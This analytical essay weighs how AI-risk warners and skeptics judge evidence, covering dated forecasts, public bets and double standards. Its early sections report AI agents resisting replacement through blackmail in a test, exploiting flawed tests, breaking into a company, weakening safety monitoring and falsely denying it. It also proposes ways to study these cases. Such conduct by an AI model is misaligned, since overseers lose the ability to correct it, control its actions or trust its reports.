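Behavior that no human shows would be better evidence of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the very strange ways that models act when given unusual inputs designed to trick them. Barnett and colleagues answer that we have no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to face inputs chosen by an adversary. Their answer is doubtful for agents on the internet, where anyone can write something for them to read. But strange behavior doesn't necessarily come from a strange drive. Optical illusions make people see things that aren't there, but this isn't evidence that people have inhuman desires.

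Researchers could learn more from the blackmail test by running one version in which the model's replacement shares its goals and another in which the replacement has opposite goals. A model protecting its goals should have much less reason for blackmail in the first version, while a model with a humanlike fear of being shut down should resist about equally in both. If the model's behavior depended mainly on how much the scene resembled a thriller, imitation would be the better explanation.

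Finding that the drives are human would be only mildly reassuring. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans. But humans differ enormously in their morals, as Hitler shows, and few people would want even an average person to have vastly more power than everyone else.

They also note that the behavior is rare, since most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic. Companies use AI for a vast number of tasks, which makes Krueger's three incidents poor evidence of a pattern. The same volume also makes rarity less comforting, because even rare behavior can happen every day.

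### When an explanation is reassuring

Doctors know how rabies damages the brain, and it still kills almost everyone who develops symptoms. Knowing why something happened makes it less dangerous only if the cause was unusual or people can remove it. If the cause is common and hard to remove, understanding it is a reason to expect the same thing again.

The deflating explanation of o1's behavior was correct, but it should have worried people. It implied that an AI told to get something would use whatever route a badly designed test left open, and it gave no reason to expect the harm to stay small. The harm was small in 2024 because the model lacked skill. It could pass some high-school-level hacking challenges but no college-level ones. Two years later, far more capable agents took a similar test and broke into a real company.

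Theorists of instrumental convergence deserve credit for predicting this sort of behavior. But the same prediction follows from Cappos's plainer account, in which models pursue their assigned goals by any available means unless trained not to. The July incident therefore supports both accounts over the idea that software does only what its makers intend, but it isn't evidence for either one over the other.

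It is harder to say whether the problem grows with capability. Barnett and colleagues are right that models had become much more obedient by GPT-5. But if the share of tasks that go wrong fell to a tenth while people gave agents a hundred times as many tasks, there would be ten times as many failures, and a more capable agent could do more damage in each. Companies would help settle this by publishing how often agents act without permission per million tasks and how serious each case was.

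| Explanation | It is reassuring if | It isn't reassuring if |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt asked for the behavior | Nobody outside a test would write such a prompt | Criminals or ordinary users would |
| The model was imitating stories about AI | Developers can train the habit away | It continues when agents have real access |
| Testers set up the test badly | They repair it and the behavior stops | The next model finds another gap |
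| The agent was too persistent | Clear limits reliably stop it | Developers discover each missing limit only after an incident |

OpenAI's suggestion of "benign" over-persistence belongs in the last row. "Benign" describes the agent's motive, but weakening safety monitoring makes it just as hard for people to see what is happening, whatever the motive. The motive still matters for deciding what to do next. A merely persistent agent should leave the monitoring alone once its instructions clearly forbid tampering with it, whereas a hostile one might learn to hide the tampering better. OpenAI could test this if it kept records that the agents couldn't alter.

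Over-persistence explains the false denial much less well, because the agent had already acted. Language models often make false statements about their own work, so the denial may have been an ordinary error. Investigators could compare how accurately agents report forbidden actions and harmless ones. If the error rates are similar, the agents are probably just bad at reporting what they did. An agent that misreports only its forbidden actions can no longer be described well as having an ordinary fault.

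## Dated forecasts and bets by both sides

People who name a date and say what would count as success can't easily reinterpret their forecast later. Capability skeptics and people who warn about AI risk have both made such forecasts, and some can now be checked because their dates have passed.

Checking bets before their deadline is unfair to skeptics. Someone who bets that a machine will do something by 2030 can win as soon as it does, but a skeptic who bets against it can't win until 2030. Forecasts of human extinction are unfair to warners, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one.

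### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament on long-term risks. Participants included superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. They gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, as the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Subject experts gave 8.6%. An AI won gold in July 2025.

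One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He found errors in the same direction on many other questions.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
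|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
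| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, yet he had given only a 7% chance of the last result by December 2027. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

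These errors were correlated. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd admits that his early forecasts were often halfway between the faster trend and the slower one before it. If others did the same, that one mistake would make their forecasts too slow on nearly every test. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

The famous forecasts of earlier decades were usually too optimistic. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists a 1958 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within eight years. The site collects failed forecasts, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

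Another site, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five predictions by September, and only the one about the olympiad came true. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by then. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and marks each one as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. This may explain why its results look like the opposite of Todd's finding.

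### Pinker's doubts and Alexander's reply

Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist at Harvard, is both a capability skeptic and a risk skeptic. Alexander (2026) writes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker has doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was.

Pinker's fullest statement is a June 2022 essay, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had been collecting silly mistakes by GPT-3. For example, it couldn't reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. "Perhaps, though I doubt it," Pinker wrote. He agreed with Marcus and Davis that the models had no internal picture of the world, and that huge amounts of training text could at best compensate for this.

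Pinker himself asked whether critics who kept finding new blunders in new models would be moving the goalposts. He answered that Marcus and Davis were testing a scientific hypothesis, that human language works the way GPT-3 does. Scientists shouldn't settle such a question with one fixed test, because they need more sensitive tests as they learn more. He noted that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words of training, while children speak quite well after three years. That is still good evidence that GPT-3 and children learn differently, however well later models talk.

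But this defense doesn't cover his forecast. He had given a reason for expecting the blunders to continue, and GPT-4 handled the trophies correctly. Either the models had acquired something like a picture of the world or they didn't need one, and either possibility counts against his reason. In February 2023 he noted that chatbots couldn't infer that someone alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

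Pinker gave no dates or probabilities, so it's impossible to say exactly how wrong he was. He said in advance that even a model without blunders wouldn't be approaching general intelligence, because he considers the concept meaningless, so he hasn't moved a goalpost on that point. But his prediction of "just better and better gadgets" is compatible with almost any progress. He took more risk with his specific claims about GPT-3. He wrote that nobody used it to answer email or draft legal briefs because it was built to continue text and not to express intentions. ChatGPT appeared five months later, and people soon used it for both tasks.

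Aaronson replied that people would know vastly more by the end of the decade, including whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs. By 2026, language models could produce such proofs.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined, saying that such debates are a spectator sport and that bets should be about verifiable predictions. He still considered most stories of AI doom preposterous, including the one about a machine that turns human bodies into paperclips. He argued that people who tell such stories treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation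 and experiment. He had illustrated the last point in 2022 with an Einstein sped up a thousandfold, who would still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials.

Alexander answered that his argument needs only the commonsense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and at some point an AI will surpass people, since nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of that. He added that abilities tend to rise together. The models best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, and psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, rats and other primates.

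Pinker had considered this kind of evidence in 2022. He compared general intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how a car moves. That is a fair point about explanation, but the number may be enough for forecasting. Someone who knows nothing about engines can still predict that the car with more horsepower will climb a hill faster.

Alexander's argument gives no date for AI surpassing people, and it doesn't show that a more intelligent machine would be dangerous. Pinker's point about experiments has held up reasonably well so far, because the most spectacular results of 2026 were in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. Alexander and Pinker could test that point with a forecast about medicine. If AI shortened the search for new drugs but not the trials, Pinker would be right about what limits progress.

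### Marcus's predictions and his bet with Brundage

Gary Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, gave no date for the wall. He did better with short-term predictions. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models about as good as GPT-4, price wars, no reliable cure for made-up answers and no massive advance. Most of this came true, although o3's results that December make the last prediction debatable.

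Marcus did much worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the kind of progress that followed. Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

Marcus has also put money on his views. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had just left OpenAI, where he worked on policy. They listed ten tasks:

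- following the plot of a new film
- doing the same with a new novel
- writing short biographies without inventing anything
- writing legal briefs without inventing cases
- learning almost any new video game within hours
- writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize
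- converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

The odds favor Marcus, who comes out ahead on average if he has more than a one-in-eleven chance of winning. He could therefore accept the bet without thinking that AI would probably fail. Brundage needed to be at least 91% sure of success to expect a profit.

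The bet still has a year to run. Three of the tasks require work worthy of a major prize, and Brundage needs AI to do at least one of them even if it does the other seven. A panel of judges will have to decide, for instance, whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer. If AI does the other seven tasks but none of these three, Marcus will win the bet but have little reason to say that AI hit a wall.

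Public rhetoric can make the two sides look further apart than they are. By June 2022 Marcus and Alexander had both proposed bets about what AI would do by 2030, and Aaronson noticed that their probabilities differed much less than their language did.

### Bets on whether a machine really succeeded

Alexander made his own bet in June 2022 with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that image generators would soon be able to put several objects together correctly. They agreed on five prompts, including one for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten attempts for three of the five prompts.

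Alexander declared victory three months later, using pictures from Google's Imagen. The people with access to Imagen couldn't use it to draw humans, so the pictures showed robots. Readers objected to the robots and argued about whether details in the pictures were correct, and he withdrew the claim. Marcus also objected that a few handpicked pictures couldn't show that a model understood how the parts of a sentence fit together. In July 2025 Alexander tried the prompts on GPT-4o, which had gained its image generator before the deadline. It succeeded on all five, which ended the bet.

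Written terms didn't prevent an argument over the early result, but they limited it to what the pictures showed. They also worked against the person who wanted to declare success too soon, so agreed terms don't restrain only skeptics. The bet couldn't settle Marcus's broader question about understanding, because nobody had agreed on a test for it.

The economist Bryan Caplan changed his mind faster. In January 2023 he tested ChatGPT on an exam from his course at George Mason University and gave its answers a D. He then bet Matthew Barnett, who later wrote the critique of MIRI's claims about human values, that no AI would get an A on at least five of six such exams before 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the original exam within three months.

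Caplan thought the answers might have leaked into GPT-4's training data, so he gave it a new exam and graded it as he graded his students. A poor grade would have counted in his favor, but GPT-4 got another A. He wrote that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf. He expected to lose the bet, although he had never lost a public bet before.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

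In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. He later worked at OpenAI and left because he didn't trust the company to handle powerful AI responsibly. Williams says the story has held up surprisingly well. More than a year before ChatGPT, it predicted popular chatbots, enormous investment and systems that break a large task into steps. It was less accurate about society. In the story, AI propaganda and censorship have split the internet by 2026 into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. The real internet is politically divided, but not nearly to that extent.

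In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, a figure from the organization that published it. The scenario underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

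At 70–90% of the original pace, the world would reach the point that the scenario places at the end of 2027 between spring 2028 and early 2029. But this calculation assumes a steady pace, whereas the scenario depends on a sharp acceleration in 2027 as AI systems improve each other. So far, people can check only the part of the scenario that skeptics found easiest to accept.

Pinker returned to the scenario in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and remarked that 2027 was only six weeks away. He acknowledged that its creators had considered 2027 the most likely year, and that their median estimates were later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and each later year less, still expects to wait beyond 2027. The date was also for the arrival of extremely capable AI. In the passage Pinker quotes, people are still alive until mid-2030, so a quiet 2027 wouldn't refute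 the part about extinction. If AI research hasn't sped up dramatically by 2029, that will count heavily against the scenario.

### Dated warnings of harm

Some warnings of disaster have already failed. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would probably wipe out humanity, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out in a 2022 essay. Yudkowsky was about 20 at the time and has since disowned his early writing. The warning was about nanotechnology, not AI, but it is still relevant to how much anyone should trust his reasoning about machines that nobody has built yet.

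Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. AI didn't replace them, and Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The first year passed without large effects on employment, but the warning can still come true before mid-2030.

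Most warnings of extinction give a probability rather than a prediction, which makes them very hard to score. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford (2026) quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)* and doubts that such numbers are much better than made-up ones. Pinker calls them "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of his exchange with Alexander.

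Suppose Hubinger's figure is exactly 10% and a skeptic's is 0.1%. Hubinger then gives a quiet decade a probability of 0.9, and the skeptic gives it 0.999. A quiet decade would therefore favor the skeptic only slightly, by a likelihood ratio of 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. An onlooker who had trusted the two equally should then be about 53% confident in the skeptic.

A claim of near-certainty is easier to test. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years, and Marcus dismissed the claim. If everyone is alive in 2031, Marcus will have been right, but Coxon will have been wrong only if "might" meant something close to "will".

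MIRI's warning is even harder to check by waiting, because it applies only if someone builds smarter-than-human AI. But in *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues write that they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. People can check in 2045 whether such AI exists.

Someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win, so in 2017 Caplan and Yudkowsky agreed that Caplan would pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Plenty of people borrow at such rates without expecting the world to end, so we can infer little from the bet about how worried Yudkowsky was.

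In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller compares warnings about AI with a century of mistaken predictions about war. After the First World War, a British prime minister said the next war would wipe out European civilization. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving unstoppably toward nuclear war. These mistakes are good reasons to distrust anyone who calls a catastrophe inevitable, but they are weaker evidence against a 10% risk. An event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen, and fear of nuclear war led governments to take precautions.

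### Two groups look for a question that would settle it

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out whether any forecast could bring the two sides closer to agreement. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for an adversarial collaboration. Over eight weeks, they read and discussed each other's arguments and proposed questions whose answers might change their minds.

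The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or something comparably bad, fell from 25% to 20%. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. By the end, members of each group could explain the other's position fairly well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

The most useful question the researchers found with an answer due by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would report that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5% on average, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

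The difficulty is partly arithmetical. Suppose everyone agrees that an alarming report is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. After such a report, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% should raise it to 71%, and someone who put it at 0.12% should raise it to 1.2%. Both have responded correctly to the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. One such report can't bring estimates this far apart together, although several in a row eventually would.

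The groups agreed more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome for humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The skeptics expected society to change slowly and to have time to respond.

The institute's 2022 tournament is a more direct test of whether accuracy about capability is a sign of good judgment about catastrophe. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between participants' accuracy on the first questions to come due and how worried they were about extinction. The superforecasters, who had been so wrong about the olympiad, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their error is a reason to trust that figure less, but it doesn't show what the right figure is.

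A large 2024 survey of AI researchers has the same problem. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,580 respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Warners often cite this as expert opinion. But the survey's median respondent also expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in about 2054, which was 28 years too late. Either side could use this error. A warner could argue that people who underestimated AI's progress probably underestimated its danger too, and a skeptic could argue that they simply aren't good at forecasting.

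### Conceding the direction but not the speed

Williams calls himself a "responsible" skeptic, meaning someone who accepts that AI is improving quickly and doesn't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, but who doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years. He divides the view he doubts into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far better than people at nearly every mental task, and that those systems will change the world very soon after they arrive.

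He concedes that the first claim already has some support. The length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019, and has doubled every three to four months since 2024. The evaluator METR also found that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration.

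Williams's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary changes are rare, so people should require extraordinary evidence before expecting the largest and fastest one in history. This is a reasonable starting point, but it needs numbers. Someone who considered the 2026 results in mathematics equally far-fetched should now put less trust in their sense of what is far-fetched. But a proof doesn't have to get through factories, regulators or elections, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast AI can change an economy.

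He believes the warners are right about where AI is heading, and that the best skeptical arguments show at most that they are wrong about speed and scale. This may be too generous to the warners, because "AI will become more capable and more important" is a very safe forecast. It would also come true if AI only brought Pinker's better and better gadgets. The three claims are risky only because they specify a speed.

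Speed also affects how dangerous the change would be. Governments can learn from accidents and correct their mistakes if AI takes thirty years to transform the world, but they may not be able to if it takes three. Williams doubts the faster scenario, but he says that none of the skeptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that governments and the public should give serious weight to the chance that the people he calls crazy are right.

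## Are the two sides held to the same standard?

Capability skeptics who play down a machine's success usually do so by revising what counts as intelligence. Warners who play down a quiet outcome are explaining something that didn't happen rather than something that did, and they usually do it by describing what would have happened otherwise.

Both moves bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1, so the result becomes only weak evidence against what the speaker already believed. Either explanation can be honest, but the ways of checking them are very different.

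| | A skeptic after a machine's success | A warner after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What everyone can see | The machine did the task | The harm didn't occur |
| What the explanation revises | What the task shows about intelligence | What would have happened with fewer precautions or more time |
| How to check it | Run the machine again with new questions or different instructions | Look for blocked attempts, or compare places that took fewer precautions |
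| What can stay in dispute | Whether that way of doing the task is intelligent | Whether the harm would have come in this case |

Skeptics can test their explanations more easily than people who warn about AI risks can. If skeptics suspect that a model memorized the answers, they can write new questions and test it again the same day. Nobody can rerun the spring of 2019 with the full GPT-2 available to everyone. People who warned about its release can only use other evidence to estimate what would have happened, and the estimate will depend on their assumptions. The Y2K repairs show how much such assumptions matter. Several countries, including Italy and Russia, spent far less than the United States and also had few serious failures. This suggests that the danger was exaggerated, unless those countries escaped because much of their software came from companies that had already repaired it.

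People who warn about AI risk have the clearer concept to work with, since it is easy to tell whether humanity is extinct. Inspecting a machine may not settle whether it thinks, which is what Hofstadter and McDermott disagreed about in the case of Deep Blue.

The contrast isn't absolute. A skeptic who says that a model would have failed on fresh questions is also making a claim about something that didn't happen, though one that is easy to test. And people who warn about AI risk sometimes revise a concept. A reader's comment at Astral Codex Ten quotes the complaint that safety advocates feared AIs trained with 10²³ calculations and then, when those turned out to be safe, feared AIs trained with 10²⁴. If the complaint is accurate, the advocates were changing what counts as "dangerous" much as skeptics change what counts as "intelligent". They could argue that a larger model may do things a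 smaller one can't, but they would then have to say what the extra size adds.

### Four cases and the same questions

The four questions about a changed standard work for both sides.

| Case | Did the speaker hold the old standard first? | Is the result the only reason for the change? | Could a future result count against the belief? | Does the rule apply to others too? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
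| Strong skeptic case: Davis and Morgenstern on Winograd schemas | Yes, and they admitted it | No, stricter tests exposed weaknesses | Partly, since they named only tasks that might be necessary | Yes, people can take the stricter tests | Mostly honest learning |
| Weak skeptic case: the essayist in The American Scholar | The standard never changed | There was no change to explain | No | No, people get credit for what others taught them | Nothing moved, but nothing can count |
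| Strong warner case: Kovařík on the good conduct of language models | Nobody has shown that he held a different one | No, he doubts that the conduct will survive greater capability | Yes, models that nobody can jailbreak | Not quite, but he can name the difference | Honest and open to evidence |
| Weak warner case: Soares on specifying human values | Largely, in 2016 and 2017 | No, but his argument sets a stricter standard than the old one | Barely, since he called his own test loosely related | Doubtful | Probably moved, perhaps sincerely |

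The essayist and Soares are the two weak cases, for different reasons. The essayist's standard hasn't moved, but it is the least open to evidence of the four. Soares did name a test, but his standard seems to have moved. Most warners would object if a skeptic did the same, for example by naming conversation as the first obstacle to machine intelligence and then calling it a side issue after ChatGPT.

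Kovařík holds machines to a standard that people could not meet. Fraudsters talk honest employees into breaking rules every day. He sets this higher standard because he is worried about systems with far more power than any employee.

### Three arguments for unequal standards

Some people on each side think the other side should meet a higher standard. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, daveshap applies the title's principle to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. A commenter on *When the alarm bell is silenced*, an essay about resistance to warnings of extinction, explained that such a principle is useful because so many bold theories in fundamental physics turn out to be false, which is why physicists tested quantum theory severely.

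The arithmetic supports the commenter. If one in ten claims of some kind is true, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 brings such a claim to even odds. If only one in 1,000 is true, it takes a ratio of 999. This is a reason to ask for more evidence in total, but not to weigh a finding differently depending on which side it helps.

The standard of evidence also depends on who decides which claims are extraordinary. The claim that AI will kill everyone sounds extraordinary, but there is also no precedent for people building machines far more capable than themselves and staying in control of them indefinitely. Someone who expects AI to stop improving before that point doesn't have to claim that people will keep control of such machines, but does have to support a forecast of where progress will stop.

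Warners, for their part, argue for unequal standards on the grounds that overlooking a real catastrophe would be much worse than preparing for an imaginary one. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $500 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A warner who puts the chance at 10% should buy it, and a skeptic who puts it at 0.1% should not. The threshold depends on the two costs, but they are no reason for either person to change their estimate of the chance.

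This is therefore an argument about what to do rather than what to believe. Police may evacuate a school after a phoned-in bomb threat even though nearly all such calls are hoaxes, and nobody concludes from the evacuation that there was probably a bomb. In the same way, a warner can ask for precautions against a danger that probably isn't real, but can't use the size of the disaster to make it seem more likely.

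*Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that precautions can restrict people's liberty, and that we should dismiss long-range forecasts made with low confidence. The loss of liberty should count against a precaution, but having low confidence in a forecast doesn't mean we can be confident it is wrong. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes people who reason that because the future of AI is completely uncertain, it will be fine. By the same reasoning, a walker who has no idea whether a mushroom is poisonous could conclude that it is safe to eat.

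The last argument is that whoever makes the newer claim has the burden of proof. At its best, this rule saves time, because people can invent claims much faster than anyone can refute them. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* makes the related complaint that forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) arriving soon rest on stories and improvised models. It argues that people who want to intervene in the world should have the sort of evidence that good policy requires.

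Either side can present its own view as the default, which an Astral Codex Ten reader called "null hypothesis football". One side assumes there is no risk until someone demonstrates it, and the other assumes there is danger until someone demonstrates safety.

Institutions assign the burden of proof according to which mistake would be worse. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, while prosecutors have to show that a defendant is guilty. These rules determine what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, not what is probably true, so a juror can vote to acquit a defendant they think is probably guilty. The burden of proof doesn't favor capability skeptics either, since "this machine has no real intelligence" is also a claim that needs evidence.

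### Harsher judgment of unwelcome evidence

People can hold their opponents to a higher standard without an argument for doing so. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published an experiment with 48 students, half in favor of capital punishment and half against it. All of them read about two studies the psychologists had invented, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. The psychologists swapped the studies' methods for some students, so that a method which supported deterrence for one group contradicted it for the other.

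Students on each side found the study that agreed with them more convincing and better conducted, whichever method it used. They also reported that reading the two studies had strengthened their original opinions. This strengthening is less certain, because later researchers who measured opinions before and after often found little change.

Selective harshness alone could produce such a change. Suppose one person puts the probability of a claim at 0.7 and another at 0.3. They read two equally good studies that point in opposite directions, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. The studies should cancel out. But if each reader credits the study that opposes their view with a ratio of only 1.5, they end at about 0.82 and 0.18. The gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to about 65, even though the evidence as a whole favored neither side.

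Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had students test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper that, unknown to the students, never changed color. Some students believed that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others believed it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting the result and were more likely to test the strip again.

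Some of this is reasonable. A student who feels well has grounds to doubt a strip that indicates an illness. But people who check only the results they dislike can end up with a biased picture, even if they carry out each check honestly. A skeptic who searches for leaked questions whenever a machine passes a test, but never asks whether a faulty setup caused a failure, will find only errors that overstated the machine's ability. A warner who searches quiet years for hidden near misses, but believes every report of a rogue agent, will find only errors that understated the danger.

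Alexander calls this sort of strictness an isolated demand for rigor. His essay, available as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014), opens with an example from the philosopher John Perry. Heraclitus taught that nobody can step into the same river twice. Perry imagines a man who claims as much right as Heraclitus to an ox that Heraclitus has bought, because the ox has changed since the sale and so is not the same animal. Perry expects that Heraclitus would quickly have found a looser idea of sameness for oxen. Nobody could have owned anything if he had applied the strict idea to everyone, but he could have taken other people's oxen by applying it only to them.

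Someone who ignores short AI timelines because they haven't been peer reviewed is making an isolated demand for rigor if their own expectation of slow progress hasn't been peer reviewed either. Someone who warns about AI risk does the same if they reject a company's safety tests because no test covers every situation, but trust a long chain of reasoning about systems that nobody has observed.

Freddie deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, accuses Alexander himself of something similar. He describes a piece in which Alexander analyzed his main subject carefully, then remarked with hardly any support that AI would transform human life within his lifetime and make the whole field of medicine obsolete. DeBoer is right that the remark needs as much support as the rest of the piece. But an author can't defend every aside where it appears, and Alexander has argued for rapid progress at length elsewhere,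 so it would be fairer to judge him on those arguments.

### Complaints of a double standard

Ed Zitron, who attacks the AI industry in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At, complained of a "massive double standard" in *How to argue with an AI booster* (2025). He wrote that skeptics are endlessly asked to prove themselves, while nobody objects when optimists take the *AI 2027* scenario seriously enough to write a New York Times feature about it.

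Zitron has a good example in Amodei's 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs. Amodei cited no data, but several news outlets repeated his figure. In *Sincerity Wins The War*, Zitron praised CNN journalist Allison Morrow for pointing out both the missing evidence and Amodei's interest in making his product sound powerful.

Zitron then asked for a single company that had laid off ten or so people and replaced them with AI. A few paragraphs later he wanted two or three more examples, and then ten. Although this resembles goalpost moving, nobody had met his first demand before he raised it, and he had a reason to ask for more, since Amodei was talking about half of a whole class of jobs. The main problem with the demand is that Amodei's forecast covered one to five years, so a lack of examples within weeks is very little evidence against it.

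Zitron's rules for his opponents are stricter than his rules for his readers. He advises readers to make AI enthusiasts name a date and hold them to it, but tells the same readers that defining what would impress them "isn't your job", because they are the customers. Customers can turn down a product without giving a reason, but Zitron also claims in the same piece that AI agents "don't work at all", and a person who makes a claim like that should be able to say what would refute it.

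A year later, in *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (2026), he conceded that language models can be useful for speeding up small units of work, but called their cost inexcusable. This is less of a retreat than it seems, because in 2025 he had already granted that the models help some software engineers and called them financially ruinous.

Zitron's forecasts have done badly. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) quotes Dan Luu, who found wrong predictions up to November 2025 and, after that, mostly ones that were "either non-falsifiable or resolve in the future". Of those later predictions, only the non-falsifiable ones are a fault. According to The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, Zitron began suggesting that OpenAI counts free usage as revenue as his earlier arguments stopped working, while saying he had no proof. He had criticized Amodei for the same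 kind of claim.

In *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026), another skeptic, complains that believers in AI treat a request for evidence as a lack of faith. He describes a wave of online abuse against researchers who criticize AI, several of them women. He says companies surely orchestrated part of the abuse, but offers no evidence that they did.

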